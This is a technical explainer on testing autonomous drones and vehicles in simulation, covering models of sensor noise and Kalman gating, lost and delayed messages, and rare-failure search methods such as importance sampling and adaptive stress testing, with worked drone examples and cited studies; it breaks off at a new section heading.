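The weight K equals P/(P + R), where P is the variance (the squared standard deviation) that the filter assigns to its prediction, and R is the variance it assigns to the reading. With standard deviations of 0.1 metres for the prediction and 0.5 for the reading, K = 0.01/0.26, or about 0.04. One reading that is a metre too high moves the estimate by about 4 centimetres. If K stays the same, a hundred such readings in a row move it by about 98 centimetres.

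The control software then receives the wrong estimate. Gallo divides an aircraft's total deviation from its planned path into navigation error, the gap between the true and estimated positions, and flight technical error, the gap between the estimated and planned positions. Better control can reduce only the flight technical error, so it could not have helped the drone that hovered at 8 metres while its log showed 10.

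Most estimators also have a rejection gate, a rule that discards readings too far from the prediction. A typical gate discards a reading if its difference from the prediction is more than three times the expected spread of that difference, √(P + R). For the drone the expected spread is about 0.51 metres, so the gate discards any reading more than about 1.53 metres from the prediction. This protects the estimate from an isolated wild reading, such as one from a laser pulse that hits a passing bird.

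The gate can also discard true readings. Suppose a fault makes the rangefinder read too high, and the error grows by 1 centimetre with each reading while P and R stay the same. Each reading lies only about 0.26 metres from the prediction, so the gate accepts it and the estimate rises with the error. After 250 readings, the rangefinder is wrong by 2.5 metres and the estimate by about 2.25. The drone steers by the estimate, so it has sunk by about 2.25 metres. If the fault now clears, the correct readings lie about 2.25 metres from the prediction, and the gate discards more than nine in ten of them.

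The surroundings can cause the same problem without any fault. When the drone flies past the edge of a roof, its height above the surface below jumps by several metres, and the gate may discard the correct readings. Designers often make the gate widen or the estimator restart after a run of rejections. To test that recovery, a simulation needs errors that build up slowly and end suddenly, and it should record how long the estimator goes without accepting a reading.

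### Where to put the noise

Testers can corrupt the raw sensor data and feed it to the real perception software. This is the most direct test, because nobody has to guess how the software will react to a blurred image, but it can be slow. Lambertenghi and colleagues had to corrupt each lidar scan within 200 milliseconds for the car to drive normally. Two detailed snow simulations averaged about 22 and 36 seconds per scan, so the team replaced them with an approximation that took under 2 milliseconds.

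The alternative is to leave out the perception software and corrupt the list of objects it would have produced. This requires a perception error model, which specifies how often the software misses an object, how often it reports one that isn't there, and how far off its position estimates are. *Learning to Fly* does a simple version of this by adding Gaussian noise to the few numbers that describe where the target appears in the image, rather than to the image itself. Such models run fast, but they are accurate only if engineers give them accurate error rates.

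Simulations also have to represent how long sensor errors last. Suppose the drone's software processes ten images a second and misses a swimmer in 10 per cent of them. If each miss is independent, the probability of missing the swimmer for two whole seconds is 0.1²⁰, which is practically zero. But if a swimmer missed in one image has a 95 per cent chance of being missed in the next, the average miss lasts 20 images, or two seconds. Both models have the same overall miss rate, but only the second is likely to send the drone down onto the swimmer.

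Noise in the estimated position can do more harm than noise in the image. In *ProtoVis-Nav* (2026), a simulated drone reached its goal in 50.8 per cent of flights with clean inputs, 49.5 per cent with camera noise, and 46.4 per cent with noise in its position and heading. A test limited to camera images would have missed the larger of the two effects. However, noise in pixels and noise in metres have no common scale, so the comparison does not prove that the drone is generally more sensitive to position errors.

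### Learning the noise from data

Engineers can also fit an error model to recorded data. Moss, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment*, did this to get a cheap substitute for the sensors and perception software, which they needed in order to search for likely failures. They start by running the full simulator and recording the true state of the scene, s, and the error in the perceived state, x. They then train a neural network to estimate how probable each error is in a given state:

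η(x, s) = Σ πₖ(s) N(x; μₖ(s), Σₖ(s))

This is a weighted sum of Gaussian distributions, in which the weights πₖ, the means μₖ and the spreads Σₖ all depend on the state. In the drone's version, the error in a swimmer's estimated position might be within half a metre from a height of 10 metres and within 2 metres from a height of 40 metres. A second Gaussian could represent occasional large errors, such as when the drone mistakes a floating log for the swimmer.

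Moss and colleagues checked the method by adding Gaussian noise of known size to the positions of cars and testing whether the network could recover it. They scored the results by the difference between two distributions, which is zero when they match. In one test the learned model scored 0.16, while Gaussians with randomly chosen parameters scored 21.9. This was an easy test, because a sum of two Gaussians can reproduce a single Gaussian exactly.

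The recordings also came from a simulator, so the learned model reproduces any flaw in the simulated sensors. Recordings from real flights would avoid this, but they need an independent measurement of the truth, such as the surveyed position of a dummy in the water. The formula also calculates the probability of an error at each moment only from the state at that moment. Unless the state includes what the software perceived a moment earlier, the model treats a two-second miss as a series of independent errors and greatly underestimates its probability.

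### Why independent Gaussian noise is the mildest test

In *Anytime-Valid Sequential Verification for Sensing-Efficient Robot Navigation under Perception Uncertainty*, Korchi and Waga (2026) simulated a robot that crosses a map divided into squares. Each scan gives every visible square a noisy reading, centred on +1 if the square is occupied and −1 if it is free. One version of the robot scans until it has enough evidence that the squares ahead are free. The threshold for that evidence is designed to keep the chance of a collision in a mission at or below 5 per cent. The other version takes four scans at each position and moves on. The table shows how many missions each version completed.

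| Noise in the readings | Scans until the evidence suffices | Always four scans |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, standard deviation 0.6 to 1.2 | 324 of 324 | 324 of 324 |
| Independent, standard deviation 1.5 | 40 of 54 | 54 of 54 |
| Standard deviation 1.2, with a lasting bias in each square | 0 of 54 | 30 of 54, with 7 collisions |

The study has no noise-free run, so the top row serves as the baseline. Within that row, noise slowed the robot that waited for evidence, which needed about 64 scans per mission at the lowest level and 191 at the highest. Under stronger independent noise it abandoned 14 missions but hit nothing. Under a lasting bias it completed no missions, because scanning the same square again repeats the same error. It came to a standstill in 52 missions and found no route in the other two, and it avoided collisions only because it stopped. The 5 per cent limit no longer applied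 either, since its derivation assumes independent errors.

For a system that combines readings over time, independent Gaussian noise is usually the mildest test among types of noise of the same size. The errors cancel, and one larger than five standard deviations occurs less than once in a million readings. A standard Kalman filter also assumes this kind of noise, so a simulation that uses it tests the filter under the conditions it was designed for. Gaussian noise is popular because it takes a single number to specify and one line of code to add.

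In *Reinforcement learning for UAV flight controls*, Khanzada, Maqsood and Basit (2025) trained five learning algorithms to fly a simulated fixed-wing drone and compared them with a conventional controller. The simulation includes detailed aerodynamics, gusts, and control surfaces that respond with a realistic lag, but its sensor errors are only Gaussian noise on measurements such as pressure and altitude, and its delays are fixed. The researchers acknowledge that they left out satellite outages and hardware failures. The learned controllers coped better with gusts than the conventional one, but that result doesn't show how they would handle an altimeter that reads high for a whole flight.

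### What graded corruption does to real perception software

Gaussian noise can substantially affect software that processes each image or scan separately, because the errors may not average out. Lambertenghi and colleagues tested this on a full-size car driving at 20 kilometres an hour on a public street. They corrupted the live sensor data, choosing from 72 kinds of corruption at graded severities. One driving system was a neural network that steered directly from camera images. The other used lidar to detect obstacles and then planned a path around them. The team recorded three undisturbed drives as a baseline and measured how far the corrupted drives strayed from them. In a separate set of three clean runs, the camera network finished the route all three times.

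With the camera, the car finished the route under the strongest Gaussian noise. With lidar, Gaussian noise ended the drive at two of the three severities, once because the car left the road and once because it collided with something.

The team had first applied the same corruptions to recorded data, but the results were a poor guide to how the car drove. On the recordings, Gaussian noise and a filter that keeps only an image's fine detail caused the same average steering error. On the street, the filter at full strength caused a collision after 96 per cent of the route. Scattering isolated false values through the lidar scan left 96 per cent of detections intact on average, yet the car failed at all three severities. Randomly thinning out the points left only 74 per cent intact, but the car finished even at the highest severity. During the drives, parked cars briefly vanished from the detections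 and reappeared. This flicker, which an average detection rate does not show, may have kept the planner from settling on a path.

Most combinations of corruption and severity got only one drive, so some of these outcomes may be due to chance. Simulated runs are easy to repeat. In *RoboVAST*, Pasch, Wiest and colleagues (2026) ran a simulated indoor robot 20 times in each of 1,792 configurations, with up to 15 per cent of its laser readings missing and four levels of Gaussian noise, including none. The robot passed a run if its summed position error stayed within 0.3 metres, which it did in 82.8 per cent of runs. That figure pools clean and corrupted runs, so it does not show how much of the failure rate the noise caused. Only a third of the failures came from configurations that failed all 20 times, compared with 94 per cent in a separate set of obstacle-clearance tests. A tester who ran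 each noisy configuration once would therefore have passed many that fail some of the time.

A second sensor may help when the first one degrades. Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues tested seven navigation programs and compared each with its own performance on clean data. When camera frames randomly went black, the success rates of three programs that rely on the camera alone fell by 22 to 27 per cent. Of two programs that also use depth, one fell by 15 per cent and the other did not fall at all. The programs also differ in other ways, such as whether they follow spoken-style directions or look for an object, so depth may not explain the whole difference.

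Even crude image corruption can be useful in training. Lambertenghi and colleagues retrained their camera network on a mixture of clean and artificially corrupted images, then tested it on drives with mud or raindrops on the windscreen, in sun glare and on wet ground. It finished all 12 drives, while the original network finished one. Both finished all three drives in clean conditions. The artificial corruptions did not closely match real mud or glare, so a noise model may help make a system more robust even if it is too inaccurate to predict how often the system will fail. All these drives used one car on the street where the network had trained, so it is unclear how well the improvement would carry over to other roads.

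## How is disrupted information flow simulated, and what does it do?

Even an accurate sensor reading can do harm if it arrives too late, so simulations disrupt communication links as well as sensors. Engineers distinguish three kinds of link because they fail for different reasons. The first connects software modules inside one vehicle through memory and cables. It rarely loses messages, but an overloaded processor can delay them. The second connects vehicles in a team, which often share a radio channel, so one vehicle's video can delay another's position reports. The third connects a vehicle to its operator and is often the longest. Terrain or a jammer can cut it, and the operator's reaction time adds to the delay.

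A simulator can disrupt any of these links in five basic ways.

| Disruption | What the simulator does | Example in the valley |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Deletes the message | An order to stop never reaches the drone |
| Delay | Holds the message for a fixed or random time | The operator sees where the drone was a second ago |
| Reordering | Lets later messages overtake earlier ones | The operator sends "descend" and then "stop", but "descend" arrives last |
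| Reduced capacity | Limits the bits per second, then queues or discards the rest | The video falls behind |
| False content | Alters a message or inserts a new one | The drone receives an approval that nobody sent |

Reduced capacity can cause long delays even when no messages are lost. Suppose a drone sends 2 megabits of video a second and a ridge cuts the link's capacity to 1.5 megabits a second. If the radio queues what it cannot send, the queue grows by half a megabit every second. After a minute it holds 30 megabits, which take 20 seconds to transmit, so an image taken then reaches the operator 20 seconds late.

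### The age of information

The age of information combines the effects of loss and delay in one number, the time since the sender produced the newest message that the receiver has. *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) defines it as Δ(t) = t − u(t), where t is the current time and u(t) is when the sender produced that message. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) credits the measure to Kaul, Yates and Gruteser (2012).

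Suppose the drone reports its position five times a second and each report takes 0.1 seconds to arrive. The operator's information is 0.1 seconds old when a report arrives and 0.3 seconds old just before the next one. If the link loses ten reports in a row, its age reaches 2.3 seconds. The reports that do arrive still take only 0.1 seconds, so a test that records only their delay will not show the gap.

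Old information can still be correct. A five-second-old image of an empty roof is accurate if nobody has climbed onto it since. *Information Latency* (2026) therefore distinguishes the age of information from the age of incorrect information, which measures how long the receiver's belief has been wrong. A simulator can compute both because it contains the true state of the valley, but a drone in flight can compute only the age of information, and its clock must be synchronized with the sender's to do so.

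### Independent losses and bursts

The simplest model of loss deletes each message with the same probability, regardless of whether the previous one was lost. If the drone's link loses 10 per cent of its messages this way, the probability that one message arrives and at least the next ten do not is 0.9 × 0.1¹⁰ = 9 × 10⁻¹¹. A gap of ten or more messages therefore begins about once in 11 billion messages, or about once in 70 years at five messages a second.

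Real radio links often fail in bursts, because whatever blocked one message is still there for the next. The Gilbert–Elliott model represents this with a link that is either good or bad. In its simplest form, the link delivers every message while it is good and none while it is bad. Between one message and the next, it turns from good to bad with probability p and from bad to good with probability r. *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G* (2026) gives the long-run share of lost messages, L, and the average burst length, B:

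L = p/(p + r) and B = 1/r

Testers usually know L and B, from which they can calculate r = 1/B and p = Lr/(1 − L). If the drone's link is dead a tenth of the time, in bursts that average ten messages, then L = 0.1 and B = 10, so r = 0.1 and p ≈ 0.011.

1. The probabilities are r = 1/10 = 0.1 and p = 0.1 × 0.1/0.9, or about 0.011.
2. A burst begins when a good link turns bad, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.011 = 0.01 at each message. That is once in 100 messages, or every 20 seconds.
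3. The burst reaches ten messages if the link then stays bad nine more times, which has a probability of 0.9⁹, or about 0.39.
4. A gap of at least ten messages therefore begins with probability 0.01 × 0.39 = 0.0039, which is once in about 258 messages, or 52 seconds.

The example design domain limits radio gaps to two seconds. Both links lose a tenth of their messages, but during a 20-minute flight, the link that loses them in bursts would reach that limit about 23 times, while the link with independent losses would almost certainly never reach it.

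The choice of model can also make a remedy look better than it is. If the drone sends every message twice and losses are independent, the link loses both copies 1 per cent of the time. In the burst model, the message after a lost one is also lost with probability 0.9, so the link loses both copies 9 per cent of the time.

*AgentComm-Bench* (Bansal and Gangwani, 2026) measured this effect with four simulated agents on a 20-by-20 grid. A coordinator sent each agent the points it had to reach. When the link lost 40 per cent of messages independently, sending each message twice raised the share of points reached from 55.0 to 86.1 per cent. When the same proportion was lost in bursts, the share rose only from 58.3 to 68.3 per cent. The second copy also took up capacity, so when both methods had to use the same number of bits, the duplicated messages had to be half as long and could no longer describe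 half the grid. The agents then reached only 34.2 per cent of their points even on a perfect link.

Testers can also simulate the wrong kind of loss by accident. *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G* describes a network emulator, a program that imposes losses and delays on real traffic. Earlier versions set only the first of the two probabilities, so profiles meant to produce bursts produced independent losses. A later version used the requested loss rate as p, so a setting of 1 per cent implied a loss rate of 2.78 per cent, and a setting of 3 per cent implied 6.98 per cent. The same mistake with the drone's figures, p = 0.1 and r = 0.1, would leave the link down half the time.

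Engineers can estimate both probabilities from a recording of the real link. If the sender numbers its messages, the missing numbers show which messages the link lost and how long each burst of losses lasted, as in *Reliability and Error Burst Length Analysis of Wireless Multi-Connectivity* (2019). Engineers also have to decide when a late message counts as lost. *Enabling On-Demand Cyber-Physical Control Applications with UAV Access Points* (2022) sets a deadline and treats any later message as a failure. It applies the model to a link relayed by a drone, which fails if either half fails. If each half is independently down 10 per cent of the time, the whole link is down 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent, of the time.

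The Gilbert–Elliott model fits the valley poorly because its bursts of signal loss begin and end at random. A ridge blocks the radio whenever the drone is behind it, so the simulated radio has to depend on the drone's position.

### Connecting a network simulator to a physical one

Robot simulators usually lack radio models, and wireless simulators lack physics (*Closed-Loop Sionna-Isaac Sim Co-Simulation Framework*, 2026). Co-simulation connects the two, but they handle time differently. A physical simulator advances in fixed steps, while a network simulator jumps from one event to the next, such as the arrival of a message. *ROS-NetSim* (Calvo-Fullana, Mox and colleagues, 2021) solves this by running both for the same short window and starting the next window only when both have finished.

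1. The physical simulator moves the vehicles. It reports their positions and whether anything blocks the straight line between each pair.
2. The connecting software intercepts the messages that the vehicles' real programs send. It tells the network simulator how long each one is and where it is going.
3. The network simulator works out which messages get through and how many errors they contain.
4. The connecting software delivers those messages. The vehicles' programs react to them, and the next window begins.

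A longer window makes the simulation faster but less accurate, because the radio conditions stay fixed until the window ends. With a one-second window, the search drone could fly 10 metres behind a ridge before the simulated radio conditions changed. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues used a one-millisecond window.

In a demonstration of the method, two drones patrolled a site of about 180 by 120 metres with several buildings. The drones exchanged roughly 8 megabits a second when they were about 30 metres apart with a clear view of each other. Buildings between them cut this to 1 or 2 megabits a second. When they were more than 100 metres apart with several buildings in the way, the rate fell almost to zero for about 20 seconds. Many simpler simulators let vehicles communicate perfectly whenever they are within a fixed range. If that range covered the whole site, such a simulator would have shown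 none of these drops.

*PRoID* (2026), a study of robots exploring buildings, uses a somewhat more flexible rule, in which two robots' positions determine whether they can communicate. A rule like this can account for walls, but it cannot represent a slow link.

A simulation based on position alone also leaves out the traffic from other vehicles. In a 5G network, the base station divides its capacity among all the robots, so each robot's delay depends partly on what its teammates send. The queue that delays one message usually delays the next. *Network-in-the-Loop at Scale* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared a detailed network model with a simpler one that gave each message an independent random delay. Even with delays drawn from the detailed model's results, the simpler model underestimated the tail of the age distribution, which contains the oldest information, by a factor of about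 three. A robot can also make its own delays worse if it responds to late reports by sending more reports.

Detailed network models used to be too slow for large experiments. One process of a standard network simulator kept pace with only 48 robots, while a version of Zhang and colleagues' model handled about a million robots on one graphics processor. They checked the model's accuracy mainly by comparing it with another simulator, which would not reveal any errors the two share.

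In *5G-NetBotSim*, Golmohammadi, Garuda and colleagues (2026) ran working 5G network software between two simulated robots. One robot sent its position ten times a second, and the other tried to stay two metres away from it. The second robot's average error was 0.460 metres with good radio conditions and 0.558 metres with poor ones, so most of the error was present even with a good connection. The difference was clearest in turns. The researchers also recorded when each message reached each stage of its journey, which let them separate network delay from delay in the robot's own software.

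### What disruption does to a team

The harm depends partly on how the team uses its messages. Only the coordinator told Bansal and Gangwani's agents where to go, so every disruption hurt their performance. The table shows the share of points they reached under each disruption at its highest level.

| Disruption | Points reached |
|---|---|
| None | 96.7% |
| Every message delayed by half a second | 65.8% |
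| Clocks up to 10 steps apart | 52.2% |
| 80% of messages lost, independently | 10.0% |
| No capacity | 3.6% |
| Information not refreshed for 20 steps | 2.5% |

The table shows that old information can be as bad as none, since agents without any messages reached 3.6 per cent by wandering at random. This does not mean that old information is generally worse than lost messages, because the highest levels of the two are not equally severe.

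In another of their tasks, the agents combined their lists of detected objects, keeping every object that any agent reported. Lost messages did no harm, but outdated or false reports filled the list with objects that weren't there. The team's score, which counts both missed and false detections, fell from 95.8 to 14.0. Agents that ignored one another still scored 95.8. The task exaggerates the danger, because communication could lower the score but not raise it.

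Lost messages do less harm to vehicles that can fall back on their own sensors. *SwarmDrive* (2026) simulates cars that share what they see at a junction with a blocked view. Their success rate fell from 95.3 per cent with no message loss to 90.6 per cent with 10 per cent loss and 76.9 per cent with 40 per cent loss. In a separate test, the loss rate depended on the number of cars. One car succeeded 69.8 per cent of the time, and four cars succeeded 92.6 per cent. With eight cars, 18.6 per cent of messages were lost and success fell to 86.5 per cent. Engineers who assume a fixed loss rate would miss this drop and might conclude that more cars are always better.

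Memory can also help drones cope with disrupted communication. In *Shepherd Grid Strategy* (2025), simulated interceptor drones that remembered their formation succeeded in 85 to 90 per cent of missions with 20 to 40 per cent loss, compared with 45 to 50 per cent for drones that relied on continuous coordination. Beyond 60 per cent loss, both methods did much worse.

Tests that vary one disruption at a time can miss the effects of disruptions that occur together. Electromagnetic interference, for example, can degrade radar and radio at the same time, as Barua (2026) notes in *Risk-Aware AI Architecture for BVLOS UAV Safety*. The hardest level in *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026) combines 50 per cent message loss with a short radio range, three times the usual noise and an incomplete map. The study also varies these factors separately,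 which helps identify the cause when a drone fails.

### How one loss leads to another

Deleting one link at a time on paper can show the immediate consequences of losing it, but a simulation can follow those consequences further. In *Agent swarms*, Kinsler, Holman and colleagues (2023) simulated 20 agents that try to stay in touch while sending as few messages as possible. Each agent has to aim its messages, and it knows its teammates' positions only from what they last sent. If agent A loses track of agent B, A's messages start to miss, so B loses track of A and B's replies miss too.

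The model gives each agent's belief about each teammate an accuracy, Φ, between 0 and 1. The accuracy decays with time and returns to 1 when a message from that teammate arrives. It never falls below a minimum, set at 0.1 in one group of runs, which is the chance of hitting the teammate by luck. In a simplified version with a steady flow of information, the accuracy settles at the value that satisfies this equation:

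Φ² + (r − 1)Φ − 0.1r = 0

Here r is the rate at which beliefs decay divided by the rate at which well-aimed messages get through. It is unrelated to the r in the burst model. An accuracy of 0.8 requires r to be about 0.23, so well-aimed messages have to get through about 4.4 times as fast as beliefs decay. An accuracy of 0.9 requires them to get through about nine times as fast.

In the full simulation, faster decay turned a well-informed swarm into one whose members found each other only by chance. At intermediate decay rates, accuracy varied widely from one pair of agents to another, so some links could be broken even when the average accuracy was good.

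Kinsler and colleagues also tested a rule meant to reduce the number of messages, under which an agent stopped contacting any teammate that had not recently confirmed hearing from it. The rule cut traffic on useless links, but the agents never reopened a link, so a run of bad luck could permanently close a good one. At the highest decay rates, every link had closed after about 30,000 time steps, a failure that a short test would have missed. They describe the model as too abstract to apply directly to real swarms. It has no movement or radio physics, and agents do not pass on news about one another.

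Software can partly make up for missing information by extrapolating. Li and Feng (2026), in *Task Graph Generation for Heterogeneous UAV Swarms in Partially Observable Adversarial Environments*, simulated 8 to 32 drones defending a boundary. When the drones lose sight of a target, their software moves the target's estimated position along its last known course for a limited time and lowers the confidence assigned to that estimate. This would work for a swimmer drifting steadily at one metre a second, but if the swimmer grabs a tree, the estimate will be five metres off after five seconds.

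Li and Feng's program produced a plan that passed the simulator's checks 94.5 per cent of the time. They acknowledge that the simulator does not fully reproduce flight dynamics, hardware failures, drift in the drones' own position estimates or the protocols that carry individual messages. The 94.5 per cent figure therefore does not measure how often the plans would work if a burst of lost messages prevented half the team from receiving them. Li and Feng propose calibrating the simulator with communication recordings before testing on real hardware.

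Missing messages also lead to duplicated work. Suppose two drones each have time to search 20 of the valley's 40 roofs. If they share their progress, they can cover all 40. If they lose contact and choose roofs at random, they duplicate 20 × 20/40 = 10 roofs on average and leave 10 unsearched. In *MEF-Explore* (2025), simulated robots took longer to explore and succeeded less often when they could not share positions and maps.

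Robots can avoid some of this by returning to radio range to exchange maps, but the trip takes time. In *Communication-Constrained Multi-Robot Exploration With Adaptive Communication Windows* (2026), each robot estimates what making contact will require before it commits to the trip. For the rescue, a false report that a roof has been searched is worse than a missing one, because it may mean that nobody visits the roof at all, whereas a missing report leads to a second visit.

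An operator can also send a new message based on old information. Suppose falling capacity has delayed the drone's video by three seconds. The operator studies an image for 1.5 seconds and approves a descent, and the approval arrives 0.1 seconds later. The drone has a rule against descending on an approval more than a second old, but this approval is only 0.1 seconds old, so the rule allows the descent. The image the operator studied, however, is now 4.6 seconds old. A swimmer drifting at a metre a second may have moved 4.6 metres in that time, more than the 3-metre minimum distance in the drone's safety requirement. To catch this, the simulation has to record the age of both the image and the approval when the drone acts.

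### Faults and false messages

A false message can arrive on time, so measuring the loss rate or the age of information will not detect it. *Mission Assurance for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (Siil, 2021) presents DESCRETE, a testbed that simulates underwater vehicles, which have to cope without a human operator, and inserts faults and cyberattacks into their systems. In the test mission, a vehicle follows an underwater sightseeing route. A separate resilience module checks the plan, monitors the tour, and issues warnings or corrections. If these are not enough, it can permanently override the vehicle's normal control.

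Siil also developed a method for deciding which weaknesses to fix first. Analysts trace each mission objective to the capabilities and systems it depends on, then ask what would happen if each system failed. They fix or reduce the most serious problems and repeat the analysis, which Siil did four times for the simulated vehicle. The method helps engineers spend a limited budget on the failures that matter most to the mission, but Siil tested it on only one vehicle and one kind of mission.

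When there is an operator, the outcome also depends on whether that person notices the attack and responds well. *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (2020), a University of Virginia project, put pilots recruited at the US Air Force Institute of Technology in charge of a simulated surveillance drone under cyberattack, with help from a support system called Sentinel. The pilots decided how to confirm that something was wrong and which recovery option to use, weighing each option's quality against the mission time it would use. After each scenario, they recorded their reasons and how confident they were.

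The researchers expected a pilot with Sentinel to choose better solutions than either would alone. The project's summary presents this as a hypothesis and gives no scores, so the experiment is more useful as a model for future tests than as evidence that the pairing works. The researchers also wanted pilots to stay suspicious when there was no alert and not accept every recommendation blindly. A test of that balance has to include missions without any attack, because otherwise a pilot who distrusts every message would appear to perform perfectly.

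## How are rare failures found without running every scenario?

A mature system fails under very few combinations of sensor errors, lost messages, gusts and other disturbances. Testers should choose which combinations to run based on what they want to know.

### Three aims

Let x be the sequence of all disturbances in one flight, such as gusts, sensor errors and radio gaps, and let p(x) be how likely that sequence is. Corso and colleagues use x and p(x) to state their three aims of testing.

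| Aim | What testers look for | What it helps them decide |
|---|---|---|
| Falsification | Any x that makes the system fail | What is broken |
| Most-likely failure analysis | The failing x with the highest p(x) | What to fix first |
| Failure probability estimation | The total probability of every failing x | Whether to fly |

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, point out that the probability of the likeliest failure is an upper limit on the probability of any other single failure. The combined probability of all failures can exceed that limit. If the search drone's likeliest path to a crash has a probability of one in a million per flight, and 5,000 other paths are almost as likely, it will crash about once in 200 flights.

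*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that estimating the probability of failure can also serve the aims of finding individual failures and identifying the most likely ones, because the estimate involves working out where the system fails. The obstacle is the number of simulation runs this takes.

### What random sampling costs

The simplest method is to draw the disturbances at random from the distribution p, simulate each flight, and count the failures. If the true failure rate is P and the testers simulate n flights, the standard error of their estimate, as a fraction of P, is about 1/√(nP). For an error of 10 per cent, nP has to be 100, so the testers need to see about a hundred failures. If the drone fails once in a million flights, that takes about 100 million simulated flights.

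A thousand computers, each simulating 20-minute flights a hundred times faster than real time, would need two weeks. If the software runs properly only in real time, they would need almost four years, and they would have to start again after every significant change to the software.

Often the testers see no failures at all. If each flight has a probability P of failing, the probability of n flights without a failure is (1 − P)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when P is about 3/n. This is known as the rule of three. After 3,000 flights without a failure, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. They would need three million such flights to show with the same confidence that it is below one in a million.

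The rule applies only to the conditions the simulator samples from. If the simulated radio loses each message independently, 3,000 flights will almost certainly contain no two-second gap, so the result does not apply to a drone that loses its signal behind a ridge. The flights also have to be a random sample. Flights an engineer chose by hand do not support the same conclusion, however many finish without a failure.

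### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures common in the simulator and then corrects for having done so. The testers draw disturbances from a different distribution, q, which produces more of the dangerous ones. Each failure then counts in proportion to how much likelier it is under p than under q:

P ≈ (1/n) Σ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), summed over the flights that failed

Suppose a long radio gap occurs in 1 descent in 1,000, and the drone fails in a tenth of the descents that have one. The true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, and random sampling would need a million descents to estimate it to within 10 per cent. If the testers put a long gap into half of the simulated descents, they correct for the extra gaps by giving each failure a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. In 2,000 descents, about 1,000 have a gap and 100 fail, so the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.002/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. The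 error is again about 10 per cent, but the test needs only 2,000 descents instead of a million.

The method depends on a good guess about which conditions cause failures. If the drone also fails once among the thousand descents without a gap, that failure has a weight of about 2 and raises the estimate from 1 to 11 in 10,000. If the testers had put a gap into every descent, they could not have seen that kind of failure, and their estimate would have looked precise while leaving it out. A good q is especially hard to choose when a failure needs a particular sequence of disturbances. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) therefore lets q change with the state of the system during a run.

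### How adaptive stress testing works

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a higher score. The program controls the disturbances instead of the vehicle. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) define the goal as finding the sequence of disturbances x₀, x₁, … whose probabilities have the largest product, provided the run ends in a failure.

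For the drone, a search would run like this.

1. The simulator puts the drone at the start of its descent.
2. At each time step, the search program chooses the disturbances, such as a gust, an error in the height reading and whether the next message gets through.
3. The simulator applies them and lets the drone's software react. It returns the probability of those disturbances and reports whether the drone has failed.
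4. When the drone fails or the time runs out, the program adds up its score, adjusts its choices and starts again.

Each step adds the logarithm of the probability of the chosen disturbances to the run's score, so unlikely choices lower the score more. A run that ends without a failure also gets a large penalty, which grows with the distance by which the drone avoided failing. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among runs that end in failure, the likeliest scores best. The table shows three invented runs of three steps, with a penalty of 10,000 plus 1,000 for each metre by which the drone avoided failing.

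| Probabilities at each step | Outcome | Sum of logarithms | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | Failure | −6.9 | 0 | −6.9 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.0001 | Failure | −9.4 | 0 | −9.4 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | Safe by 4 metres | −0.3 | −14,000 | −14,000.3 |

Three fairly unusual disturbances score higher than a single very rare one because together they are about 12 times as likely. The size of the penalty also matters. If it were only 4, one for each metre, the safe run would have the highest score, −4.3, and the program would learn not to disturb the drone. The distance term helps early in the search, when no run has failed yet, by showing which runs came closest to failing. Robustness values can serve the same purpose when the requirement is more complicated than a distance.

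### Why the search controls noise as well as other actors

Many failures require a sensor error to coincide with a dangerous event. For example, a pedestrian may step out just as the car's sensors overestimate their distance. To cause a collision by controlling only the pedestrian or only the sensors, a search would need the pedestrian to leap in front of the car or the sensors to make an enormous error.

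Suppose the drone breaks its height limit when a gust and the error in its height reading, each measured in its own standard deviations, add up to four. For Gaussian disturbances, the relative likelihood of a deviation of z standard deviations is e^(−z²/2). A gust of four standard deviations with a perfect reading therefore has a relative likelihood of e⁻⁸. A gust of two with a reading error of two has a relative likelihood of e⁻² × e⁻² = e⁻⁴, which is about 55 times higher. A program that can vary only one of the two disturbances will miss this likelier failure and make the system look safer than it is.

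### Aircraft that nearly collide

Lee and colleagues developed the method on ACAS X, software that warns pilots of an approaching aircraft and instructs them to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration gave them prototypes as compiled programs whose internal state they could not read. Their search therefore chose the seeds for the simulator's random numbers rather than the disturbances themselves. To return to an earlier moment in a simulation, it replayed the seeds that had led there. The method they used, Monte Carlo tree search, treats each sequence of seeds as a branch. It spends most of its runs on branches that have scored well and some on branches it has rarely tried.

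The failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 between three. Random sampling found none in the two-aircraft encounters with the same computing time.

The 18 per cent is not a failure rate, because the researchers picked starting positions that were likely to lead to trouble and the search was designed to cause it. In a separate random simulation of about six million encounters, a later version of ACAS X had a near collision in about 1.7 of every 10,000.

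In several of the failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that the simulated pilots took to respond, so each pilot obeyed an instruction that had become wrong. In some three-aircraft encounters, all three received the same instruction and gained no vertical separation. The software coordinated aircraft in pairs, and each aircraft had received conflicting messages from the other two. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

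Lee and colleagues also ran two simulators side by side to look for cases where only one system fails. From 2,700 starting encounters, they found 10 that led to a near collision with ACAS X but not with its predecessor, TCAS, and 22 that led to one with TCAS but not with ACAS X. Engineers could compare two versions of the drone's software in the same way to check whether an update has introduced new failures.

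These tests are weak evidence about sensor noise, because the simulated sensors had none. The search controlled only how the pilots flew when they had no instruction to follow.

### A car at a pedestrian crossing

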